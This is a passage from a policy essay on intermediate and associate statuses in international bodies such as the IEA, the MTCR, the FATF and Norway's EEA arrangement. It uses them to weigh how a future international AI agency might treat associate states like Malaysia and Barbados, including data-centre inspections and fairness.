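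Fifty associates like Barbados would make the agency look close to universal while opening hardly any more computing power to inspection. Malaysia alone would probably add more. But the total computing power open to inspection can also mislead, because a developer that wants to avoid inspectors can move to a site they don't cover. If an uninspected site in Johor is large enough for a frontier training run, it matters more than its share of the world's chips suggests. The agency should publish the number of uninspected sites of that size alongside the total.

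### The International Energy Agency: few duties, many takers

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which is separate from the nuclear agency, the IAEA, shows how readily states accept a status with few obligations. Seventeen OECD countries founded the IEA in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo. Members must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of the previous year's net imports, according to the IEA's *Membership* page. They must also have a plan to cut oil consumption by up to 10 percent, have laws that make oil companies report to the government, and be able to contribute to joint oil releases.

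Only OECD countries can join the IEA, and this became a problem as energy use grew elsewhere. The Indian Express' *India seeks to join IEA* explains that the founding members had accounted for more than 60 percent of world energy demand, but by about 2015 the members' share had fallen to around 40 percent. In 2015 the IEA began to admit other countries as associates. Associates take part in policy discussions but not in decisions, and S&P Global notes that they don't have to hold strategic reserves.

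The IEA had 14 association countries in July 2026. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, said in February that the "IEA family" now accounted for more than 80 percent of global energy use, according to Hindustan Times' *India's full membership in final stages*. Share of energy use is a better measure than the number of countries because it gives China more weight than a small importer. But it still measures who takes part in the discussions, not how much oil governments must hold for a crisis.

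The difference mattered in March 2026, when war in the Middle East disrupted oil supplies. The 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, the largest release in the agency's history. India had no such commitment, but its government welcomed the decision and said it "stands ready to take appropriate measures", according to News On AIR's *India Welcomes IEA’s Decision to Release Emergency Oil Stocks Amid Supply Disruptions* (2026). Birol thanked India, Colombia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam for their support. None of the five was on the agency's list of full members, although Al-Monitor's *IEA's Asian members begin deploying emergency oil reserves* (2026) described them as members.

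Support from large importers may have helped to calm the oil market, but only IEA members committed the 400 million barrels (IEA, 2026). Association gave the IEA a working relationship with India but no claim on Indian oil. An AI agency would be in the same position if its associates attended meetings but did not open their data centres.

### Who wanted more than association

Two of the largest countries that accepted association later wanted full membership. India became an associate in 2017 and asked for full membership in October 2023, mainly because it wanted a part in the agency's decisions. In early 2024 members agreed to start talks, and two years later Birol said the talks were in their "final stages". Brazil also asked for full membership, and in February 2026 the members invited it to begin the process.

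The IEA admits only OECD members, which keeps both Brazil and India from full membership. Brazil is already negotiating to join the OECD, but India is not. IEA members could amend the agency's founding treaty to admit India. Nobuo Tanaka, a former head of the agency, suggested that they could also agree unanimously on a "quasi-full membership" under the existing treaty (S&P Global, 2024).

India's oil stocks are the other obstacle. The IEA put them at 243 million barrels of crude, or about 66 days of net imports, according to Argus Media. On those figures, India would need almost 90 million more barrels to reach 90 days, unless its stocks of refined fuel made up the difference. If the agency had insisted on 90 days of stocks from the start, it would probably have had no formal tie with India in 2017.

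The other official candidates are Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel and Romania. The Indian Express reported in February 2026 that Colombia had become the 33rd member, but the agency still listed it as a candidate in July.

Countries did not give up full membership of the International Energy Agency (IEA) in large numbers after it created associate status. The IEA had about 30 members a decade ago and has 32 now. But this doesn't show that a status with fewer duties is harmless, because the IEA created it for countries outside the OECD, which could not become members anyway. Existing members could not move to it. An AI agency could copy this by offering associate status only to states that fail a published test, such as whether they have enough trained officials to carry out a member's duties.

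Such a rule has a drawback when a member is unhappy. Before the February meeting, the United States threatened to leave the IEA unless the agency did less to promote action on climate change. If the United States had been able to become an associate, it might have chosen that over leaving. For an AI agency, such a step down would be worse than full membership but better than having no access at all, provided that associates had to admit inspectors.

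### Missile exports: the duties without the seat

Unlike IEA associates, who join the discussions and have few duties, adherents to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) take on nearly all the duties of membership without joining its discussions. The regime is an informal group of 35 states, called partners, that restrict exports of missiles, drones and components that could help deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

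Since 2014, any non-partner state has been able to become an official adherent by writing to the regime, without the partners' approval. The state promises to control every item on the partners' list according to their guidelines, including any items they add later.

*The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) shows that adherents receive little in return. They can attend briefings on changes to the list, propose changes of their own and meet the regime's chair. The partners may also agree to share presentations from their meetings on licensing and enforcement. Most of this depends on how interested the current chair is. States only considering adherence can attend the same briefings, so a government gains hardly anything by formally adhering.

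Few states have formally declared that they adhere to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) guidelines. Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan had done so by 2022, and the MTCR's *Membership* page now also lists Cyprus. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that governments may see adherence as "second class membership" and fear that it will never lead to full membership. Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia follow the guidelines less formally, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

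All four official adherents have faced opposition to full membership. The partners admit new members by consensus, and Russia had refused every EU or NATO applicant since 2004, which ruled out Estonia and Latvia. Türkiye blocked Cyprus for many years, and several partners opposed Kazakhstan. Adherence has therefore attracted states that could not become members rather than states that found the duties too heavy. Adherents' duties are no lighter than members', so their example does not support the claim that states which refuse full duties will accept lighter ones.

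Outsiders cannot say how well the adherents comply because the regime has no inspectors, each government decides on its own exports, and the partners keep information on refused licences and illicit purchases confidential. The best-known case, China, is discouraging. It agreed to follow the guidelines in 1992, but the United States has since imposed sanctions on it over missile exports, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017). The United States also opposed China's application for membership, citing weak export controls. This is a single case judged by a rival, and China never made the formal declaration introduced in 2014.

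The number of adherents is also a poor guide to missile exports. Thirteen states exported new missiles with a range above 280 kilometres between 1987 and 2021, and eight of them are partners. The other five, China, Iran, Israel, Libya and North Korea, are not official adherents. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already apply the guidelines without any formal status. Some states would have controlled these exports anyway, because a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires all states to have effective export controls.

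An AI agency should still publish its standards and invite every state to adopt them, because this takes little effort and some governments will adopt them. But it should not count a state's computing power as covered based only on a promise it can't check.

### Money laundering: pressure on those who stay out

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies much less on making its intermediate status attractive. Its regional bodies use FATF's method to review how well their own members apply FATF standards, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* page.

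A jurisdiction can't easily avoid these reviews. The task force can examine it solely because it doesn't belong to a regional body or doesn't let the results be published promptly. Poor results can also lead to an examination, and the task force may then name the jurisdiction publicly, as it did with Barbados. In the three-state example, this is like making C worse off if it stays outside.

By the end of 2021, reviewers had assessed 120 of the 205 jurisdictions committed to the FATF standards. FATF (2022) compared its own members with jurisdictions that belonged only to a regional body.

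| Average ratings | FATF members | Regional bodies only | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and rules compliant or largely compliant | 85% | 73% | 76% |
| Measures substantially or highly effective | 43% | 14% | 21% |

Associates, the jurisdictions without a seat in the task force, have adopted most of its rules, and their score is not far behind that of its members. Across both groups, satisfactory compliance with the technical rules rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent. But the associates' results in practice are much worse. On understanding and responding to their own risks, for instance, 82 percent of members were rated substantially or highly effective, compared with 19 percent of associates.

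Intermediate status probably explains only a small part of this gap. The task force chooses members with large economies and important banks, which tend to have more money and staff for enforcement. Many of the other jurisdictions had only just finished their first study of their risks when the reviewers arrived. Full members also did poorly, with fewer than half of their effectiveness ratings satisfactory. Ninety-seven percent of all assessed jurisdictions had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering in the private sector. The task force complains that many governments take a "tick box" approach.

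Public listing seems to prompt reforms. By 2022 the task force had named more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made the required reforms and left the process. But the task force judges these reforms itself, and completing an action plan doesn't prove that money laundering has fallen. In 2025 it still found major or structural weaknesses in how nearly 70 percent of assessed jurisdictions prosecuted terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

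This is the best evidence that pressure can extend rules far beyond an organisation's members, whether or not it is fair to penalise states that had no vote on them. It also shows that the effect is weakest on enforcement. Under similar pressure, Malaysia might soon pass a law requiring data centres to report large training runs, but it would be much harder to establish from abroad whether officials in Johor enforced it. An AI agency would therefore gain more from access to the sites than from a promise to legislate.

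### The minimum duties of an AI associate

States will accept an intermediate status if it requires little of them, as at the IEA, or if refusing it would have serious consequences for them, as with the FATF. An AI agency would find it harder to make associates' duties worthwhile than to get states to accept the status. Associates seem to need at least four duties.

An associate would have to register every data centre above a set size, listing its location, owner and number of advanced chips. The threshold would spare states with little computing power. The FATF similarly considers size when it decides which poor performers to examine, and one test is whether a country's money supply exceeds five billion dollars.

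An associate would also have to admit inspectors to its registered sites, and to any unregistered site where the agency had good evidence of a large cluster. Counting chips does not show what they were used to train, so an associate would have to make data-centre operators record who rents large amounts of computing power, and notify the agency before a training run above an agreed size. It would also have to report serious incidents promptly.

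The agency could excuse associates from the rest of a full member's duties. An associate would not have to limit its own research, apply every standard to its own developers or pay full dues. It could accept inspection under a separate agreement, as states do with the IAEA.

Barbados could accept these terms easily, but it could accept a full member's inspections just as easily, so lighter duties would do little to persuade it to join.

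### Would the same states refuse these duties too?

A sceptic would object that inspection is the main reason to refuse membership, so a state that refuses to join will also refuse an associate status that includes inspection. Whether this is right depends on what makes joining a burden. In the example, the burden on C is 12 for full membership and 1 for associate status. That is realistic if most of the 12 comes from limits on research, dues or the political damage of joining. But if inspection alone accounts for 9, the burden of an associate status that includes it must be at least 9. C would then accept that status only if it were worth more than 9, when full membership is worth only 10. An offer that good would probably also tempt B to give up full membership for associate status.

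Malaysia's main worry about inspections would probably be losing customers to countries without them, since inspectors in Johor would mostly see the work of foreign companies, not national secrets. A secure supply of chips could make up for that loss, though the United States withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule before such a bargain could be tested. Malaysia's use of the missile guidelines is a modest sign that it will follow rules made by a group it doesn't belong to, although export paperwork is much less intrusive than inspection.

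The objection is probably correct for the United States. Inspection is the duty it would be most likely to refuse, so it would stay out if associates had to admit inspectors. The agency could put little pressure on it, because the agency's strongest penalty is withholding advanced chips, and the United States controls much of that supply.

The United States might accept inspectors if China did the same, because each government would then learn what the other was building, making full membership more valuable to both. A lighter status would hinder this bargain if either government could choose it after the other had let inspectors into its laboratories.

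## Does intermediate status make states second-class participants?

Malaysia could accept all the duties of an AI associate, from registering its data centres to admitting inspectors, and still have no vote when the agency's members rewrote those duties. The agency would gain from that bargain. Whether it would be fair to Malaysia is a separate question, and critics of intermediate status think it would not. Their argument has four premises:

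1. States with an intermediate status have no vote on the organisation's rules.
2. The rules bind or affect them anyway.
3. They cannot easily move up to full membership, or leave.
4. A state in that position is subordinate to the members.

### Equal states, unequal ranks

The charge rests on the principle of sovereign equality, which nearly every government claims to accept. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its members", and the General Assembly later declared that states "have equal rights and duties". The political scientist Lora Anne Viola quotes both texts in *Stratificatory differentiation as a constitutive principle of the international system* (2013) but argues that ranking is built into the system.

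This is weak as a legal argument. The Charter article concerns the UN's own members, and the same Charter gives five of them a veto in the Security Council. A state also exercises its sovereignty by signing an association agreement.

The political argument is stronger. Viola (2020) argues in *The Closure of the International System* that international institutions achieve the gains of cooperation by limiting who has access to rights and resources. This closure, as she calls it, divides states into political equals and unequals. If she is right, denying associates a vote is part of how an organisation works, and members are unlikely to grant them one out of goodwill.

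Fehl and Freistein's *Organising Global Stratification* (2020) describes how organisations reproduce inequality through two connected processes, sorting states into categories and distributing rights and resources. If Barbados, which has few specialists, became an observer in an AI agency, its officials would not see confidential test results and would learn less than their colleagues in member states. Five years later, the country might look even less ready for membership, even if nobody intended this. But Fehl and Freistein's *Institutional Mechanisms of Global Inequality Reproduction* (2014) argues that organisations can also reduce inequality, so the theory does not predict which effect a particular status will have.

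Making every state a full member would not necessarily solve the problem. Viola finds that wider membership may improve formal equality while making decision-making procedures less equal, both in the UN, at its founding and during its main period of expansion, and in the G20. This happened to the IAEA members that could not compete on equal terms for a Board seat. An AI agency with 190 full members and a council of 20 might give Barbados a vote at the annual meeting but no part in the decisions made between meetings.

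### Norway and the laws of the EU

Norway is the clearest test of the claim that non-members must follow rules they cannot vote on. The European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, in force since January 1994, brings Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein into the EU's single market, where goods, services, capital and workers move freely. The agreement excludes a few fields, such as farming and fisheries policy. The three countries are effectively associates, with a large share of an EU member's duties and no vote.

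A new EU market law reaches Norway in several steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the law and may consult Norwegian experts. EU governments and the European Parliament then amend and adopt it, and Norway has no seat in either group. Next, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein consider whether the law falls within the European Economic Area agreement. If it does, they must take a common position and agree with the EU in a joint committee on how to add it. Norway's parliament, the Storting, must consent if the law requires new legislation or money, or is especially important. Finally, a surveillance authority and a court, both separate from the EU's institutions, check that the three countries apply the rules.

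Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can refuse to add an EU law to the European Economic Area agreement, but the part of the agreement that the law affects may then be suspended. Norwegian companies in that field could lose their secure access to the EU's single market.

Norway has commissioned two large official reviews of its ties with the EU. The first, the EEA Review Committee's 900-page *Outside and Inside* (2012), found that Norway had incorporated about three-quarters of EU legislative acts under all its agreements with the EU, which also cover border controls and police cooperation. A slide presentation of the findings published by EFTA (2012), the trade association to which Norway belongs, more cautiously describes this figure as an estimate of Norway's share in EU cooperation compared with that of the most integrated members. Around 170 of Norway's 600 statutes contained EU law. The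 committee considered the lack of representation the most problematic aspect of the arrangement and described it as something Norway accepted in exchange for integration without membership.

Norway has hardly tested its right to refuse. By 2012 the agreement had taken in more than 6,000 EU acts, and Norway had refused none of them, though refusal had been proposed for 17. The committee thought a first refusal might be near because the government had said it would reject a directive opening letter delivery to competition, but a new government dropped the planned refusal in 2013.

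Norway probably has this record both because it agreed with almost everything the EU adopted and because it thought refusing would do it too much harm. The second review, published in 2024 as the Norwegian Government's *The Committee's main findings, assessments and recommendations*, attributes the low number of conflicts mainly to similar interests and priorities. But it also reports that the EU has become less tolerant of the backlog of laws Norway has yet to adopt, and increasingly links it to other issues that matter to Norway.

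The 2024 committee agreed with its predecessor that the EEA had given Norway a surplus of benefits and a "deficit in co-determination". It described the lack of political influence as a growing democratic problem, because the EU now does much more than regulate a market. New EU laws often combine market rules with security, climate or industrial policy, which makes it harder for Norway to tell which ones it has agreed to follow. Some Norwegian officials spoke of a legislative tsunami. Riekeles and Folkman (2025), who have both had careers in Brussels, go further, writing that many of the conditions on which the agreement was built have disappeared or fundamentally changed.

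*Democracy Lost* (Eriksen, 2008) gives the harshest description, calling the EEA a "crofter contract" rather than an ordinary trade agreement between equals. A crofter was a tenant who worked a plot of someone else's land on terms the owner set.

So the first two premises hold for Norway, but they do not both hold for every intermediate status. Observers at the World Health Organization and associates of the International Energy Agency also have no vote, but their status puts few obligations on them.

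The phrase "bind or affect" also covers burdens that a state would bear whatever its status, and only the burdens that a status adds can be attributed to it. A Norwegian company that exports to Germany would have to meet EU product standards even if Norway left the EEA. The tax agreement negotiated in the Inclusive Framework affects companies in Nigeria even though Nigeria declined it. Banks in Barbados would likewise use foreign AI models, tested to standards that Barbados did not write, whether or not Barbados was an observer at the agency.

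### Why Norway has kept the agreement

Norwegian voters rejected EU membership in 1972 and again, narrowly, in 1994. Norway has therefore lacked a vote in the EU largely by its own choice, as Switzerland did at the UN.

The EEA agreement has lasted because most Norwegian parties accept it. In 2012 it was the first choice of only two parties, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals, but it was the second choice of most others. This let parties that disagreed about EU membership govern together without settling the question. Between 1992 and 2011 Norway's parliament voted on 287 EU matters, 265 of them unanimously. Every government since 1994 has kept the agreement, and polls show a fairly clear and stable majority in favour of it.

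There are also economic reasons. The Norwegian Institute of International Affairs' *EEA at 30* puts the gain in real income at about 2 to 6 percent, based on available research. When the second review appeared, foreign minister Espen Barth Eide said the agreement offered more advantages than less binding ones would, according to the Norwegian Government.

This is considerable evidence of consent, but the consent may mean less than it seems. The Storting votes after the EU has settled the text, so a unanimous vote may show only that nobody thought refusal worthwhile. Norwegians also know little about the arrangement. The 2012 committee complained that on European policy "so many know so little about so much", and suggested that the form of association itself dampened debate. In 2024 the second committee again called the lack of knowledge a democratic problem, the University of Oslo reported.

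When a law does attract attention, the compromise can break down. In January 2025 the Centre Party left Norway's coalition government because Labour wanted to adopt three EU energy directives.

### Influence without a vote

Defenders of intermediate status reply that a state can influence rules without voting on them. Norway takes part in 32 of the EU's 48 agencies, the specialised bodies that help to develop and enforce EU law. The 2024 committee had the impression that this had created new opportunities for influence. It also found that Norway does best when it presents a clear position early, when some EU members share its interests, and when none has a strong opposing interest.

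Norway can help a member win an argument, but when members oppose Norway, its officials have to leave the matter to others, because the EU's decision-making bodies are closed to non-members. The 2012 committee concluded that Norway had no significant influence on the decisions that affected it. The second committee was somewhat more positive about the agencies but did not claim that they made up for Norway's lack of a vote.

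Influence of this kind also favours states with money or expertise. All 17 Norwegian ministries were working on EU matters in 2012. Norway provides nearly all the money for a fund through which it, Iceland and Liechtenstein support poorer EU members. It has also been Europe's largest supplier of pipeline gas since Russia cut deliveries in 2022. Barbados has nothing comparable to offer an AI agency. The research on memberness supports this, since most of the non-members it examined made no sustained contribution.

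Liechtenstein is a partial exception. It has about 40,000 people and takes part in the EEA alongside Norway and Iceland, helped by a secretariat in Brussels that the three countries share. It is also one of the richest countries in the world, but Caribbean states could still copy the shared secretariat.

Even a powerful state may gain little from observer status. The Arctic Council, founded in 1996 to promote environmental protection and sustainable development, has eight members, all with territory in the Arctic. Other states can only be observers. *Explaining Non-Arctic States in the Arctic Council* (Chater 2016) concludes that observers are weak actors in the Council, though states still want the status. China has money and scientists but cannot become a member because it has no Arctic territory. It became an observer in 2013, and *The Integration of Emerging Powers into Club Institutions*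 (Stephen and Stephen 2020) found it unclear whether this had been enough to satisfy the Chinese government.

### How many states have moved up

A state that lacks a vote for three years on the way to membership is in a different position from one that lacks it permanently. Five groups of states give some idea of how often states with intermediate status gain full status: the OECD's Key Partners, NATO's partners and the Antarctic Treaty's non-consultative parties, which earlier sections covered, and those in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) and BRICS.

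China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) in 2001. Mongolia became its first observer in 2004, followed by India, Iran and Pakistan in 2005, Afghanistan in 2012 and Belarus in 2015. In 2009, Sri Lanka and Belarus became the first dialogue partners, the rank below observer, and 13 others had followed by 2023.

BRICS, a looser group of large emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has no founding treaty. Its members created the category of partner country at their October 2024 summit in Kazan, Russia, when many more governments wanted to join than the members were ready to admit. Partners attend special sessions of the summits and foreign ministers' meetings, and can endorse the group's declarations.

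| Status | Period | States that have held it | Moved up | Share | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Key Partner | 2007 to November 2026 | 5 | 0 | 0% | None yet, after 19 years |
| NATO Partnership for Peace | 1994 to March 2024 | 34 | 16 | 47% | 5 to 30 years |
| Antarctic Treaty party without a vote | 1961 to April 2026 | 46 | 17 | 37% | 24 days to more than 20 years |
| SCO observer | 2004 to September 2025 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 9 to 18 years |
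| SCO dialogue partner | 2009 to September 2025 | 15 | 1 | 7% | About 15 years |
| BRICS partner country | January to December 2025 | 10 | 0 | 0% | Too early to tell |

(Belarus appears in both SCO rows because it was a dialogue partner, then an observer and, from 2024, a member. For the Antarctic Treaty, moving up means gaining a vote.)

The shares include many states that never tried to move up, which makes moving up look harder than it is. Of NATO's 34 partners, only 19 have joined or spent years trying to, and 16 of those 19 succeeded. In the SCO, four of five applicants have succeeded. Afghanistan has applied but not been admitted, and Mongolia has not applied. At least four states have applied for a vote under the Antarctic Treaty and failed, so at most 17 of 21 applicants have succeeded. But some governments may not apply because they expect a refusal, so counting only applicants can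 make moving up look easier than it is.

The table also cannot show that a status helped any state join, because the states that moved up may have been more likely to join from the start. India and Pakistan entered the SCO on the same day in 2017, and most accounts credit Russia's support for India and China's for Pakistan, not anything the two had done as observers. Iran applied in 2008, but the SCO would not admit a country under UN sanctions. Those sanctions ended in 2016, but Iran did not join until 2023.

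The table leaves out Indonesia, which was invited to become a BRICS partner but joined as a full member on 6 January 2025, less than a week after the first partnerships began. BRICS leaders had approved its candidacy in 2023, before partner status existed, so it would be a misleading example of a partner advancing to membership. Malaysia, a more typical case, applied for membership in 2024 and received partner status instead. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates had joined at the start of that year without first becoming partners, so the new status may have lengthened the route to membership for later applicants.

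All five groups admit new full members by consensus or something close to it. States usually get stuck at a lower status because a particular government objects, as Greece did to North Macedonia at NATO and Ukraine did to Belarus under the Antarctic Treaty. A different voting rule would help these states, but renaming the lower status would not. The other main obstacle is a condition that a state can never meet, such as NATO's requirement that new members be European, which rules out Egypt.

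The tiers can also change. Knecht (2023), in *Stratification gone awry*, argues that tiered membership can be a highly unstable way of institutionalising inequality. In September 2025, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation merged its observers and dialogue partners into a single partner category, which gave it ten members and 17 partners. The merger simplified the ranks below membership but left the gap between partners and members unchanged.

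A status that a state chose freely can become hard to give up, even though leaving is usually easy in law. A party to the EEA Agreement, for example, can withdraw with 12 months' notice. But Norwegian companies have spent three decades building their business around access to the single market, so withdrawal would be far more disruptive now than in 1995.

The criticism that intermediate status is a trap therefore applies only to some states. It applies to Georgia and Ukraine, which have sought NATO membership since 2008 or earlier, and to Canada under the Antarctic Treaty, but not to Norway or the neutral countries among NATO's partners.

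### Compared with what?

Whether an intermediate status is a gain or a loss depends on the alternative. It is normally a gain over exclusion, since a state could otherwise decline it, but it carries fewer rights than equal membership. Eide made the first comparison when he set the EEA against looser agreements, and the estimate of a 2 to 6 percent rise in income is also based on that comparison. Eriksen's comparison is with equal membership. Norway's official reviews did not settle the question, because the government asked neither committee to assess alternatives such as full membership.

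Comparing intermediate status with exclusion is fair when a state refuses a duty that the members accept. If the United States would not admit inspectors, it could hardly complain that it had no vote on inspections as an observer. The comparison can also be fair when members have a good reason to keep a state out, for instance because it has leaked confidential findings to criminals.

Intermediate status is unfair when a state would accept every duty of membership and is excluded only because the members prefer not to share power. Taiwan and Barbados might both be in this position. An observer's seat would be better for them than no seat, but the members would have left them no other choice.

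Members can also make exclusion worse, which distorts the comparison between exclusion and associate status. Suppose Malaysia's position before the agency exists is 0, and it falls to −3 when the members stop selling advanced chips to outsiders. As an associate, Malaysia would get most of its supply back and rise to −1. That is a gain of 2 over exclusion, but Malaysia is still worse off than before the agency existed, and the members cannot take credit for relieving a loss they caused. The restriction might still have been justified as a precaution if uninspected data centres in Johor really did endanger other countries. Its fairness would then depend on whether it went further than safety required.

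Material gains also don't fully answer the charge that intermediate status makes a state subordinate. Subordination concerns who can change the terms, so Norway could be richer because of the EEA and still be subordinate within it. A better reply is that Norway renews its consent at every election, has alternatives to the EEA and has a real right to refuse, though using it would have serious consequences. A state without these protections would have a much stronger complaint, even if it gained more money.

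### Terms that would answer the charge

The founders of an AI agency could write four protections into its treaty. Each has a drawback for the members, so existing organisations seldom offer all four.

Published criteria for moving up tell a government what it has to do and make an unfair refusal visible, but they are of little use if they are vague. The Arctic Council expects observers to have relevant expertise and to strengthen the work of the Indigenous organisations that sit with its members, but The Arctic Institute's *One Must Imagine Sisyphus Happy* points out that the Council does not make clear how to measure this. If the criteria are precise, however, a hostile state could meet them and demand a seat. An AI agency could base its criteria on conduct, such as three years of admitting inspectors and reporting incidents on time, and let a two-thirds majority refuse a qualified applicant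 for one of a few stated reasons. Members would lose their individual vetoes, which some founders would probably find hard to accept.

The agency could be required to review each associate at a fixed interval, such as every five years, and decide whether it should become a full member. The OECD has a milder rule, which requires committees to explain why a state is still an Invitee. These reviews could become a formality. Norway has held two thorough reviews of its arrangement with the EU, but they could only describe it, because the EU was not a party to them and neither committee had a mandate to propose a different one. A review would matter more if an associate that met the criteria automatically became a full member unless the members voted against it, though members could respond by admitting fewer associates. Associates should also be free to decline full membership, because some states,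 like Norway, prefer to keep their intermediate status.

Giving associates a vote on the rules that bind them would address the central complaint, but members have two serious objections. A vote would make associate status more likely to draw states away from full membership, and associates could outvote the members. Fifty small states with no data centres could relax the inspection rules for everyone, or tighten them without being affected themselves.

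The agency could meet the first objection by limiting the associates' vote to the duties they had accepted, leaving the budget, the council and the admission of new members to the full members. It could meet the second by counting the two groups' votes separately. A new inspection rule would bind the members if a majority of members approved it, and would bind the associates only if a majority of associates also approved it. Rules would take longer to adopt, so the director-general would need the power to issue temporary ones in an emergency.

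A right to refuse new rules would be a simpler alternative, and OECD Associates have something similar. But as the EEA shows, a state will almost never use such a right if refusing one rule puts a large part of the agreement at risk. When a state refuses a rule, an AI agency should limit the loss to benefits that depend directly on that rule. If Malaysia refused to contribute to a shared register of computing power, for example, it might lose access to the register but should still receive incident warnings.

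To prevent arbitrary withdrawal of a status, the treaty should state who may end it and on what grounds, as Taiwan's experience at the World Health Assembly shows. The treaty could also require a year's notice. Members would object that they sometimes need to act at once, as the OECD did when it suspended Russia. The agency could allow immediate suspension of access to confidential material, followed by a vote within 60 days, while public warnings continued. The notice period should also bind the associate. If Malaysia could expel inspectors overnight, a developer in Johor might persuade it to do so just before a risky training run.

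### Barbados and Malaysia under these terms

The same four protections would do different work for a poor state without large data centres and for a state that hosts many.

| Protection | Barbados | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Must not require computing power or a large fee | Must state whether membership would bring limits on research |
| Review date | Useful only with help to prepare for the review | Lets it seek a full vote as its data centres grow |
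| Vote on binding rules | Matters most for incident reporting | Matters most for inspection and the registration of sites |
| Protection against withdrawal | Keeps incident warnings coming | Protects the supply of chips that it received in return for inspection |

A vote on inspection would matter little to Barbados. The country's main risk is losing the warnings that its banks rely on, perhaps after a quarrel with a larger member, so protection against withdrawal matters more. It would also need money for staff, because a right to vote on incident rules is of little use if the only official who understands them is dealing with an incident that week. A shared Caribbean office, modelled on the secretariat that serves Liechtenstein, would probably increase its influence more than any of the four terms.

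But Barbados could accept a full member's duties almost as easily as an associate's, so there is little reason to make it an associate, and associate status should be compared with full membership. If dues are the obstacle, the agency could reduce them. Keeping Barbados in a lower status because it has no AI industry would fit the description of organisations that sort states by their existing advantages and then add to those advantages.

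Malaysia has a stronger claim to a vote as an associate, because the rules on data centres would bind it every day. Suppose the members lowered the registration threshold for sites from 10,000 chips to 1,000. A member without data centres might be unaffected, but Malaysian officials would have to find and register many smaller sites, and some customers might move elsewhere. Without a vote, Malaysia would have to accept such changes as Norway does, but without the three decades of similar interests that have made this tolerable for Norway.

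Malaysia also has more bargaining power than Barbados, because the members need access to Johor. Before signing, it could insist on a vote over inspection rules and a guaranteed chip supply. The guarantee would have to last longer than a year's notice, because a data centre takes years to plan, build and pay for. If members could cut off the chips after 12 months, with a decade of loans on the buildings still to repay, Malaysia would have the right to leave but could not afford to use it. A ten-year supply contract, which members could suspend only if Malaysia blocked inspections, would bring it much closer to being an equal.
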